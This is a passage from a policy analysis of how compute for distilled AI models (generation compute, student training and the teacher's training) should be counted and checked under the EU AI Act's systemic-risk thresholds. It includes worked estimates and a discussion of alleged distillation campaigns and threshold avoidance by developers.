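The guidelines' broad definition of "model" also weakens the provider's case for excluding the reinforcement learning. If the improved version and the final one are the same model, that training updated the model's parameters and should count. Including it is safer.

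The AI Office's consultation draft separated versions from new models more clearly. It proposed that, for the systemic-risk duties, a provider's own changes would normally create a distinct model if they used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The improved version would have been a separate model under that test, which would have made it easier to call it a parent. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a law firm's note, observes that the test no longer seems to apply to original providers and recommends weighing all documentation and guidance when a case is unclear.

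Casper and colleagues criticise DeepSeek for reporting that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop without including the training of R1, the reasoning model used to teach it. But DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's base weights. If the version of R1 that taught V3 also started from those weights, adding all the compute behind it would count V3's pre-training twice. The total should then add only the training that turned the base model into R1.

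A provider can show which case applies by recording which saved weights the final training run started from, which ones generated the training data, and how much compute separates the two.

### Records that show which case applies

The AI Act already requires much of this information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider's technical documentation must cover the model's training process, training data and computational resources, and the AI Office can request it. Under the guidelines, providers should also document the assumptions behind a compute estimate.

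However, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence may not have to keep the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. For an open model, the duty to keep these records can therefore depend on the total they are supposed to support. If the provider of the pruned 20-billion-parameter student wrongly treated it as distilled from fresh weights, it would calculate a total below the threshold and could conclude it didn't need the records that would reveal the mistake.

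Providers of open models must still publish a summary of their training content. The AI Office issued a template for it on 24 July 2025, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The law firm says the template is meant to help providers meet their disclosure duties and to support the enforcement of copyright and data protection law. A summary written for that purpose may help to identify a public dataset, but it is unlikely to show where a student's starting weights came from.

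## Checking a declared figure

Calculating G under the inference-only rule takes only two numbers, the teacher's active parameters and the tokens it processed. How easily an outsider can verify the result depends on who ran the teacher. A company that ran its own teacher can calculate G precisely, but it holds every record an outsider would need to check the figure. A company that bought answers through another developer's API has an invoice that the seller can confirm, but it may not know how large the teacher is.

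### Who holds the records

Token logs are the most useful record, because they cover all of the teacher's inputs and outputs, including rejected answers. Job records link each batch of generation to a date, a purpose and a version of the teacher. GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, set an upper limit on G. Invoices for tokens or chips come from another company, so the student's provider can't easily alter them. A dataset manifest lists the files the student trained on and, if the provider kept it carefully, the job that produced each file.

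| Record | In-house teacher on own chips | Open-weight teacher on rented chips | Teacher behind another company's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token logs | student's provider | student's provider | student's provider and API operator |
| Job records | student's provider | student's provider | student's provider |
| GPU-hours | student's provider | student's provider and cloud company | API operator |
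| Invoices | none | student's provider and cloud company | student's provider and API operator |
| Dataset manifest | student's provider | student's provider | student's provider |
| Teacher's active parameters | student's provider | public | API operator |

A declared figure is easiest to check when the teacher is an open-weight model run by a hosting company that charges per token. Anyone can look up the model's size, and the hosting company can confirm the token count.

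The student's training compute, S, is easier to check than the data-generation compute, G, because the evidence for S remains after the training run. An auditor can count the tokens in the training set and the parameters in the student's weights, although the provider still has to supply the number of epochs. G includes the compute used to generate rejected answers, which a provider has little reason to store, so it should at least save a token count for each job before deleting them.

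A provider could easily overlook rejected tokens. Erben and colleagues list the documents that a regulator should be able to request: cluster specifications, utilisation rates, the estimation method, training duration and the model's architecture. None of these would show how many tokens were rejected. That omission makes sense in their scheme, which does not count reusable synthetic text, but not under the Commission's guidelines.

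### Why generation is harder to measure than training

The European Commission lets providers choose between two estimation methods. The architecture-based method estimates the number of operations from the model's size and the number of tokens, as in the calculations of G above. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieved).

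Utilisation is fairly predictable in training. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 per cent for language models, and the Commission's worked examples assume 50 per cent. It is less predictable in generation because the teacher produces each answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory at every step. When the teacher generates hundreds of answers at once, one fetch serves all of them, but when it generates only a few, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. Scoring existing text is more like training in this respect.

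DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create its data. For that total, the two earlier estimates of G imply utilisation of under 2 per cent if it discarded no answers and 28 per cent if it kept one in 16. Both rates are possible, so we can't tell from the GPU-hours how many answers DeepSeek rejected.

A provider can measure utilisation by timing how fast the teacher generates tokens. If a teacher with 300 billion active parameters generates 100 tokens per second per chip, it performs 6 × 10^13 FLOP per second, or 6 per cent of an H100's peak. But this measurement uses the teacher's size and token count, so a hardware estimate based on it is no longer an independent check on the architecture-based estimate.

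Compute is also hard to measure when a company generates training data on the same chips that answer its customers' questions. Erben and colleagues note that current tools can't measure GPU utilisation separately for each process on a chip. If a teacher running in 8-bit precision shares chips with a student training in 16-bit, the correct peak speed is unclear. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the smaller format, which tends to overestimate compute. For training runs, they generally prefer the hardware-based method because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design. Token logs are better for G, however, because they can separate the teacher's work for the student from everything else on the same chips.

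Erben and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies could confirm a provider's figures, since they already record chip use for billing. This would work for an open-weight teacher run on rented chips, but it could easily miss data generation. One sign of a large training run is that a customer has tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, but a teacher can generate answers on many small groups of chips in different places, which would look much like an ordinary chatbot service. In addition, about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission might have to rely on providers voluntarily asking their cloud companies for the data.

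### How accurate the total has to be

The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent of the reported figure. The example student's reported total is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the true total could be as high as 9.4 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. If a provider reports more than about 7.7 × 10^24, the true total could be above the threshold even when the estimate is within the allowed error.

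The margin applies to the total, so G can be less accurate when it is a smaller share of the total. If S is exact, the example student's provider can be wrong about G by up to 36 per cent and stay within the margin. For the smallest DeepSeek student, G could be more than 100 times the lowest estimate and the total would still be within the margin.

Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. In 23 cases where developers had published enough information to calculate both, the two differed by an average factor of 1.4. A regulator would compare the threshold with the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product. (An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead.)

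The choice of mean hardly matters when the estimates are close, as they usually are for training, but it can matter a lot for generation. Suppose DeepSeek had applied the 50 per cent utilisation figure for training to its 5,000 GPU-hours. The hardware estimate would be 9 × 10^21 FLOP, 28 times the architecture-based estimate that assumes no discarded answers. The geometric mean would be 1.7 × 10^21 and the harmonic mean 6.2 × 10^20. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but an honest provider could produce such a gap here by using the wrong utilisation rate or forgetting to count its discarded answers.

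They also propose that providers need not track in detail operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. This would spare DeepSeek from reconstructing its G, which is at most a few per cent of the total, but it wouldn't help the example student's provider, whose G is 83 per cent. A provider would still need a rough estimate of G to know whether it was below the cut-off.

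### Estimating G from an API bill

Suppose a student has the same S as the example student, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but learns from 50 billion tokens that its provider bought from a closed model. The provider doesn't know the teacher's size, so it makes a low guess of 30 billion active parameters, a little below DeepSeek-R1's 37 billion, and a deliberately high one of 1 trillion:

Low G = 2 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^10) = 3 × 10^21 FLOP

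High G = 2 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^10) = 10^23 FLOP

The two guesses differ by a factor of 33, but the totals, 1.20 × 10^24 and 1.30 × 10^24, differ by only 8 per cent. The provider can report a figure between them and be well within the margin.

A single figure could be within 30 per cent of both totals unless the provider bought about 550 billion tokens or more. Crossing the 10^25 threshold would take 4.4 trillion tokens, even at the high guess. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), citing the magazine Fortune, gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, a model from the US AI company Anthropic. At that price, 550 billion output tokens would cost about $27 million and 4.4 trillion would cost $220 million. Cheaper models would lower the bill, but they are likely to be smaller, which would lower G.

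The teacher's size matters more when S is small. For the earlier 2-billion-parameter student, with an S of 6 × 10^22 FLOP, the same purchase would give a total of 6.3 × 10^22 or 1.6 × 10^23, depending on the teacher's size. Only the second total exceeds the 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model, although that criterion probably doesn't include G.

The provider should take the token count from the bill rather than from its saved answers, because the bill also covers prompts and rejected answers, and may include reasoning that the service charges for but doesn't display. If the total is close to a threshold, the Commission may be able to improve on the provider's guess at the teacher's size. If the AI Act applies to the teacher's developer, the Commission could learn the size by requesting the model's technical documentation, which includes its design specifications.

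### Teachers that a provider doesn't declare

These calculations assume that the provider admits to using the teacher, but some developers may have strong reasons to hide that use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026).

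Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September counts in the table below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and the February counts come from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). The estimates of G are based on an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, roughly the average length of DeepSeek-R1's training samples, and the same low and high guesses at the teacher's size.

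| Company and period | Exchanges | Low G (FLOP) | High G (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | over 150,000 | 4.5 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Moonshot, reported in February | over 3.4 million | 1.0 × 10^21 | 3.4 × 10^22 |
| MiniMax, reported in February | over 13 million | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | 4.5 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot, May to July | over 23 million | 6.9 × 10^21 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
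| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 3.6 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Zhipu, June to July | over 3.4 million | 1.0 × 10^21 | 3.4 × 10^22 |

The exchange counts are Anthropic's own allegations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who attributes an earlier accusation against Alibaba to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Anthropic later accused SenseTime too. US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on 8 September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how common the practice is in China's AI sector.

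If the counts are right, leaving out G would rarely change a model's classification. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 18 trillion tokens has an S of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Alibaba exchanges would add 1 to 43 per cent, for a total of at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP. G alone would reach 10^25 FLOP only if the teacher had 1 trillion active parameters and the average exchange exceeded 33,000 tokens. Long coding sessions could produce exchanges of that length, but much of each prompt would then repeat earlier text, which the teacher's software may not have to process again.

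A company that had obtained the answers this way would still be unlikely to declare them. Anthropic says that the accounts violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, so the company would be admitting to those violations if it reported G truthfully. It might also lack useful invoices. The Hacker News describes resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and mix them with unrelated customers' traffic.

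Some of the alleged traffic would also be hard to classify. According to Infobae, Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. If they later trained on the answers, the same forward passes both served a customer and produced training data. Those passes would probably count under the guidelines, because they generated private data that the student trained on, but the company might have logged them as customer service.

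The API operator has the best evidence of undeclared use. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to particular companies from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Such evidence may identify who collected the answers, but not which model the company trained on them or how many it discarded. Employees of the student's provider would know, and the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report violations.

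Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This check would be less useful here because a distilled student's total leaves out the teacher's training, so the student may stand out even if its provider has declared G correctly.

### Tracing generation to the final dataset

An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asks the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count. It argues that a generated dataset is unlikely to end up whole in the final training mixture, and that isolating the compute behind the part that is used is "technically infeasible". The paper responds to the 2025 consultation, and the Commission kept the requirement in its final guidelines.

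The objection is too strong for data that a company generates itself. The guidelines count discarded samples, so a provider only has to know which jobs contributed to the training set and how many tokens each job processed, not which forward passes produced the surviving text. If the generating software labels every file with a job number and the manifest keeps it, a simple script can add up the total.

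Checking a declared figure is harder when a provider generates one large dataset for several models and uses only part of it for each. Suppose the example teacher writes 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a student with an S of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP trains on a tenth of them. The provider could argue that only a tenth of the generation compute counts, because it generated the rest of the data for other models and didn't discard any of it. The guidelines don't cover this case. The student's total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP if only a tenth counts and 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP if all of it does. Both are far below the threshold, so the provider can report the higher figure without resolving the question.

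If a company generated text before it started logging job numbers, or lost those numbers when it rewrote and merged files, it has to estimate how many tokens the teacher originally wrote. A buyer of synthetic data often has to do the same. The objection is therefore reasonable for old and purchased data, but it supports allowing estimates in those cases, not removing G from the count.

### Checking the teacher's training compute instead

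Under full inheritance, a provider would have to establish T as well. With a closed teacher, that means guessing both its size and the number of tokens it trained on. If the teacher in the API example trained on between 10 and 50 trillion tokens, the range is:

Low T = 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

High T = 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The student's total would be between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That range extends from below the European threshold to above the American threshold of 10^26, so the provider couldn't classify its own model. The same uncertainty about the teacher's size changed the total by only 8 per cent under the inference-only rule.

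Published figures seldom help to check a declared figure. Erben and colleagues write that developers rarely report training compute, and that DeepSeek was the only developer of recent reasoning models to have shared details of its training methods or compute.

The AI Office might have a figure for T that the student's provider can't obtain. The lobby-register paper notes that training compute can be highly sensitive, and that under the code of practice then in draft, developers were expected to disclose it to the authorities but not to companies building on their models. The AI Office could use the figure in its own assessment, but the provider would have to decide whether to notify the Commission without it.

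None of this applies when the same company trained both models, because it already has the records for T. T may even be easier to document than G, since training is usually one planned run, while generation can involve many jobs with discarded outputs. If the teacher is open-weight, its size is public and its developer has often published the number of training tokens, so the provider can estimate T with the usual formula. Difficulty of verification is therefore a good reason to leave T out when the teacher is closed and belongs to someone else, but not when a company distils its own model.

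## How much teacher capability the total leaves out

S + G is easy to check, but it is useful only if it also tracks what the student can do. One way to test this is to compare it with the compute a developer would need to train an equally capable model without a teacher, which Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) call "adjusted compute" in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. If adjusted compute is greater than S + G, the total understates the student's capability.

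For logit distillation, there is a simple break-even point. Suppose each token that the teacher scores is worth r ordinary tokens to the student. A model of the same size would then need r × S to catch up without a teacher. Since G / S is N_T / (3 × N_S), the declared total is too low only if:

r > 1 + N_T / (3 × N_S)

The example teacher is 15 times as large as its student, so r has to exceed 6 before S + G understates the student's capability. For Gemma 2 9B, whose teacher was probably about three times its size, r has to exceed only 2. Below the break-even point, S + G overstates the student's capability.

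Distillation on generated text has a much lower break-even point because a short dataset can change a student a lot. Generating DeepSeek's text accounted for at most about 3 per cent of its smallest student's total, excluding any judging. If training on that text improved the student as much as a few per cent more pre-training would have, the total is too low.

### Distillation compared with ordinary training

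Busbridge and colleagues, a team from Apple and the University of Oxford, ran the largest controlled study of logit distillation. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's scores, on text the teacher had not trained on. The team recorded each student's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unfamiliar text.

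In one set of experiments, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes. In another, they kept four students fixed and varied the teacher's size and training data within set compute budgets to separate the effects of size and data. They then fitted a formula to 697 distilled students and compared its predictions with those of a similar formula for ordinary training. Both formulas match the measured losses to within about 1 per cent.

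Busbridge and colleagues compare the two methods under four ways of counting compute. Three correspond to the student-only count, the inference-only rule and full inheritance. The fourth counts S + T and applies to a developer that trains a teacher and reuses its stored scores for many students.

At modest budgets under the inference-only rule, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training does. In two examples from Busbridge and colleagues, a 500-million-parameter student reaches a loss of 2.4 with about three-quarters of the compute that ordinary training needs, and a 10-billion-parameter student reaches a loss of 2.2 with about half. If these figures refer to S + G, the total is about a quarter less than the compute ordinary training would need to match the first student, and about half less for the second.

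That is in doubt because the paper assigns both figures to the scenario that also counts the teacher's training. The assignment is probably a slip, since the paper's preceding paragraph states that distillation always takes more compute than ordinary training in that scenario.

The figures also assume an ideal teacher. Under the inference-only rule, the teacher's training doesn't count toward the total, so the best plan is to train a small teacher for as long as possible, which keeps G low without making the scores worse. Busbridge and colleagues capped the teacher's training at 10^17 tokens, more than 3,000 times what the example teacher trained on, and the optimum in their calculation was at that cap. A developer that minimises S + G therefore has a reason to move as much compute as it can into the teacher's training, T.

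With a more realistic teacher, G would be larger and the saving smaller. One student needed about two-thirds as many tokens as ordinary training and the other about half, so each distilled token was worth about 1.5 ordinary tokens for the first student and 2 for the second. Both values are well below 6, the point at which the example student's total would become an understatement.

Distillation's advantage shrinks as the budget grows because a model's size limits how well it can predict text. Distillation helps a student approach that limit faster but doesn't change it. With enough data, ordinary training reaches the limit, but distillation does so only if the teacher is exactly right for the student. Close to the limit, distillation takes more compute than ordinary training, even when the teacher's training isn't counted. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that starting with distillation and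 then switching to ordinary training may be more efficient.

Larger students keep benefiting from distillation up to larger budgets, but they also need better teachers. When each student trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a 198-million-parameter student did better with distillation than with ordinary training, whichever of the tested teachers it used. A 1.82-billion-parameter student did better only when its teacher had been trained on the largest budget, 10^21 FLOP. The example student trains on 500 tokens per parameter, so ordinary training would bring it fairly close to its limit, leaving less for a teacher to add.

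If the teacher's training is counted and the teacher has only one student, ordinary training gives a lower loss than distillation for the same compute, until the compute budget is so large that the two methods give the same result. We should expect this, since otherwise the most compute-efficient way to train any model would be to train a different one first. Full inheritance therefore overstates the student's capability, because a developer with S + G + T of compute could have trained a better model of that size without a teacher.

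The share of compute that the inference-only rule leaves out depends on why the developer trained the teacher. If the teacher is for one student and the developer divides compute optimally, T is about a third of the total for a student of 10 billion parameters or more and a budget of 10^25 FLOP, and much less for a student below 3 billion. For the example student, T is 88 per cent of S + G + T, which makes sense only if the teacher has other uses.

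These results concern text prediction, which is only part of what a regulator cares about. Most of the models scored close to chance on GSM8K and MMLU, so the experiments provide little evidence about reasoning or specialist knowledge. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for distillation on generated text, but did not test this. They note that in other work, logit distillation produced better models than ordinary training in the Gemma and Minitron families, while another team reported worse ones.

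### When a stronger teacher produces a weaker student

A better teacher produces a better student only up to a point. In the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, improving the teacher first lowered the student's loss and eventually raised it, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improved, the student's predictions also moved further from the teacher's, and the mismatch was greatest where the teacher was most confident.

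A simplified mathematical model suggests why this happens. Suppose the pattern to be learned is a sum of many independent components. The teacher can represent the first m of them and the student the first n, and each has a limited budget to divide among its components. While m is smaller than n, the student can copy every component the teacher adds. Once m exceeds n, the teacher uses part of its budget on components the student can't represent, and eventually has less left for the ones the student can. The student copies these weakened components, so its error rises.

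Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained on an artificial lookup task that mixed easy and hard cases. Students got worse when the teacher was too large or when a teacher of fixed size had trained on too much data. The gap between teacher and student is therefore in how much each can learn, which depends on more than size.

Two findings are strong reasons not to use T to measure what the student received. At small budgets, a large teacher with little training produces better students than an equally large one with a lot of training, even though its T is lower and its G per token is the same. The formula also needs only the teacher's loss to predict the student's, so two teachers that reach the same loss, one through size and the other through longer training, should produce equally good students even though their T differs.

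The same findings weaken the case for G. Suppose the example student's developer replaces the 300-billion-parameter teacher with one twice as large:

G = 2 × (6 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The total rises from 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the European threshold, although the student may be no better and could be worse. If the developer then uses a 240-billion-parameter teacher that was trained for longer to the same loss as the original teacher, G falls to 4.8 × 10^24 and the total to 6 × 10^24, with no change in the student.

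How the student uses the teacher's output matters too. Busbridge and colleagues trained some students on the teacher's full set of probabilities and others only on its most likely token, with the same teacher forward passes in both cases. The first group's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the second group was overconfident and became more so with more training. Thinking Machines' estimate for on-policy distillation suggests that the choice of method can matter even more for reasoning.

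Developers can also narrow the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues cite earlier work that stopped the teacher's training early to do this, and other work that passed knowledge through models of intermediate size. The second method also lowers the declared total, S + G, and could still produce a better student.

### The tenfold estimate

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten by reusing an existing model. Their estimate covers distillation and two reinforcement learning techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, trained systems guide a new one while it learns a task. Reincarnation is a broader term for using earlier systems to train a new one quickly.

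For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos rely mainly on differences in model size. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned from the much larger GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and its compute was a tenth of ChatGPT's. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the language model BERT, and DistilBERT is 40 per cent smaller than BERT. They then assume that a student ten times smaller than its teacher needs about a tenth of the compute to reach comparable capabilities.

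A smaller student uses less compute than its teacher whether or not distillation works, so the difference in their sizes doesn't show how much compute distillation saves. To measure the saving, a study would have to compare the student with a model that reached the same performance without a teacher. A tenfold difference in size would mean a tenfold saving only if the student could still do everything the teacher could.

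Pistillo and Villalobos do show one relevant comparison, a chart of performance against training compute that uses data from Gu and colleagues' *MiniLLM*. The best distilled models matched the others with 60 per cent less compute, which is a 2.5-fold saving rather than a tenfold one.

The savings in reinforcement learning are closer to tenfold. A kickstarted system matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, then exceeded its final performance by 42 per cent. For reincarnation, the savings were 10 to 15 times for matching an earlier system but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. These systems learned particular tasks by acting, so it isn't clear that the figures carry over to language models. A saving in training steps is also a saving in S, not in S + G, because the step count leaves out the teachers' forward passes.

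Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure compute savings and that better estimates may be possible. The "up to" in their claim therefore matters. Tenfold is a plausible upper figure for a well-chosen teacher and task, but their only direct evidence on language models supports a 2.5-fold saving.

### Reasoning benchmarks and general ability

The savings are larger on mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that an ordinary model would need several times as much pre-training compute to match DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It would need multiple orders of magnitude more to match them on MATH, a set of competition problems.

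The table combines Epoch AI's reported scores with approximate totals. The students' totals assume that each Qwen model trained on 18 trillion tokens, and they leave out G because it is so small. R1's total is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
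| 14B student | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.7 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME, which is harder. On GPQA Diamond, it scores 33.8 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing among the four options. A regulator that looked only at MATH would conclude that the total had missed nearly all of this student's ability, but it would find little ability to miss if it looked at GPQA Diamond instead.

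Having a teacher can't account for all of the saving of several orders of magnitude on MATH either. Any developer could match the smallest student by training another R1, which would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 24 times the student's total. Epoch AI's figure is larger because it is for pre-training compute, and pre-training is an inefficient way to learn competition mathematics. Much of the apparent saving therefore comes from R1's reasoning training.

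By the same argument, the inference-only rule understates the largest student's total by at most a factor of about 1.14, because that total is already about seven-eighths of R1's. The size of the error depends heavily on how much pre-training the student had before distillation.

For general ability, Epoch AI finds only weak evidence, which suggests that distillation gives a several-fold saving. Olmo 3, an open language model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it could have contributed at most a factor of six. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but mini models often do worse on questions that require factual recall.

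One of these comparisons measures a saving in data and the other a saving in parameters, and neither converts directly into FLOP. Epoch AI's author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities. He also suspects that developers tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, in which case the scores would overstate how much capability the student gained from its teacher.

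Reasoning in many different settings is particularly hard to learn from a teacher's answers alone. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that it typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer that wants a broadly capable student will probably have to do some of this training itself, and the compute it uses counts toward the student's total. The inference-only rule is therefore likely to leave out more of what went into a narrow mathematical skill than of what went into general ability.

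### AlphaGo Zero

In some systems, capability comes mainly from generating the training data, and S + G then gives a much better account of where that capability came from. AlphaGo Zero, for example, taught itself Go and surpassed every earlier Go program, including those trained on human games.

At each turn, its neural network suggested promising moves. A search procedure then explored the positions that could follow and produced a better choice than the network's first suggestion. The network trained on the results, which made its suggestions better and improved the next search. By the estimates of Erben and colleagues, the search used about 540 times as much compute as the training on its results. (They describe the ratio as two orders of magnitude, but their figures give nearly three.)

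If we treat the search as the teacher, G is 99.8 per cent of the total, and there is no T to leave out. The network inherited nothing from an earlier model, and the search created the information it learned from.

A frozen language model that scores a corpus is very different, because its forward passes retrieve what it learned in an earlier training run, and the compute they use depends little on how hard that was to learn. The example teacher uses 6 × 10^11 FLOP to score a token whether it trained on 3 trillion tokens or 30 trillion.

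Rejection sampling falls between the two. If the filter is an independent check, the answers that pass are better than the teacher's average answer, and some of the compute in G produced that improvement, as AlphaGo Zero's search did. But the student also benefits from what the teacher already knew, and G excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The inference-only rule is therefore most accurate when a model improves by generating and checking its own data, and least accurate when it copies a stronger model.

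### A range for the example student

Nobody has measured how much compute it would take to match a student like the one in the reference example without a teacher. We can calculate it under different assumptions for a model that also has 20 billion parameters. A developer free to choose a larger model would probably need less compute, because training a small model on 500 tokens per parameter is an inefficient way to lower its loss.

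| Assumption | Compute to match without a teacher (FLOP) | Compared with S + G (7.2 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's scores add nothing | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.17 times |
| 2.5-fold saving in S | 3 × 10^24 | 0.42 times |
| Tenfold saving in S | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 times |
| The student equals its teacher | 5.4 × 10^25 | 7.5 times |

The last row does not compare models of equal size, because a 20-billion-parameter model might never match the teacher. It gives the compute needed to train a second copy of the teacher, which is an upper bound as long as the student is no better than the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that students can surpass their teachers, but only when the student is larger.

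The second and third rows apply the savings to S because they are savings in the model's own training. The MiniLLM comparison may also have counted the teacher's passes. If so, the saving should apply to S + G, and the second figure would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The tenfold saving can't apply to S + G here because that would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the teacher's own training took.

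For general ability, the middle two rows seem the most plausible, and the declared total lies between them. The inference-only rule is roughly right for this student, but largely by luck. G is large because the teacher is large and scored every token, which happens to offset some of what the rule leaves out. On a narrow test such as MATH, the student might come close to its teacher, and the total could then be too low by a factor of up to 7.5.

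The result is worse for a student that learns from text. Suppose the same student trains on ordinary data, except for 50 billion tokens that the teacher wrote:

G = 2 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^10) = 3 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is 1.23 × 10^24 FLOP. If the text is as useful to this student as the scores were to the first student, the same two savings again give 3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the total is too low by a factor of 2.4 to 10. The two students would be equally capable, but the second's declared compute would be about a sixth of the first's.

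## Whether the total is good enough to classify a model

Developers can declare very different totals for two equally capable students, and how much that matters depends on what the threshold is for. A regulator might use a threshold to find the most capable models, focus on the developers with the most resources, or learn about a powerful model before it exists. Erben and colleagues count all three among the advantages of measuring training compute. Leaving out T affects each use differently.

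### Finding the most capable models

A threshold can target the frontier of AI or a fixed level of capability. Erben and colleagues prefer to target the frontier, using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one includes too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

Leaving T out does little harm to that aim. A student rarely outperforms its teacher unless it is larger, so the student of a leading model is usually not a leading model itself. The regulator should also already know about the teacher.

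The inference-only rule does much worse if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, because a distilled student can reach that level with a low total. Erben and colleagues expect capabilities to spread to models with less training compute anyway, as methods improve. They would respond mainly with other regulatory tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower one would also cover many older models. The regulator's capacity is also a constraint. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to about 2,000.

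The regulator also might not know about the teacher. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the example teacher, at 5.4 × 10^25, would fall below it along with its student. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold and sells only a distilled student below it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* page, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that this exclusion covers a teacher it uses only to train other models. Pistillo and Villalobos think the tactic's success would depend on whether regulators check for models that developers keep to themselves.

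They propose two remedies. One is to regulate a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, regardless of the student's own total, much as New York's repealed clause did. The other is to divide the threshold by about ten for distilled models, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in Europe. Either would cover the example student, and also the student whose declared total is 1.23 × 10^24 FLOP because it was trained on 50 billion tokens of the teacher's text.

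But unless the law set a minimum amount of distillation, either would also cover students that had learned almost nothing from the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos expected the burden to be small because fewer than 40 organisations had developed models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. But they conceded that the number could grow quickly, since a team of six made Orca.

### Counting a share of the teacher's training

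A fairer total might include only the part of T that benefited the student, but Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate that part. They add that even if someone measured how much the student improved, there would be no reliable way to convert the improvement into FLOP. For example, DeepSeek's smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on one mathematics test and about a third on another, and neither result can be used to work out how much of the teacher's compute to count.

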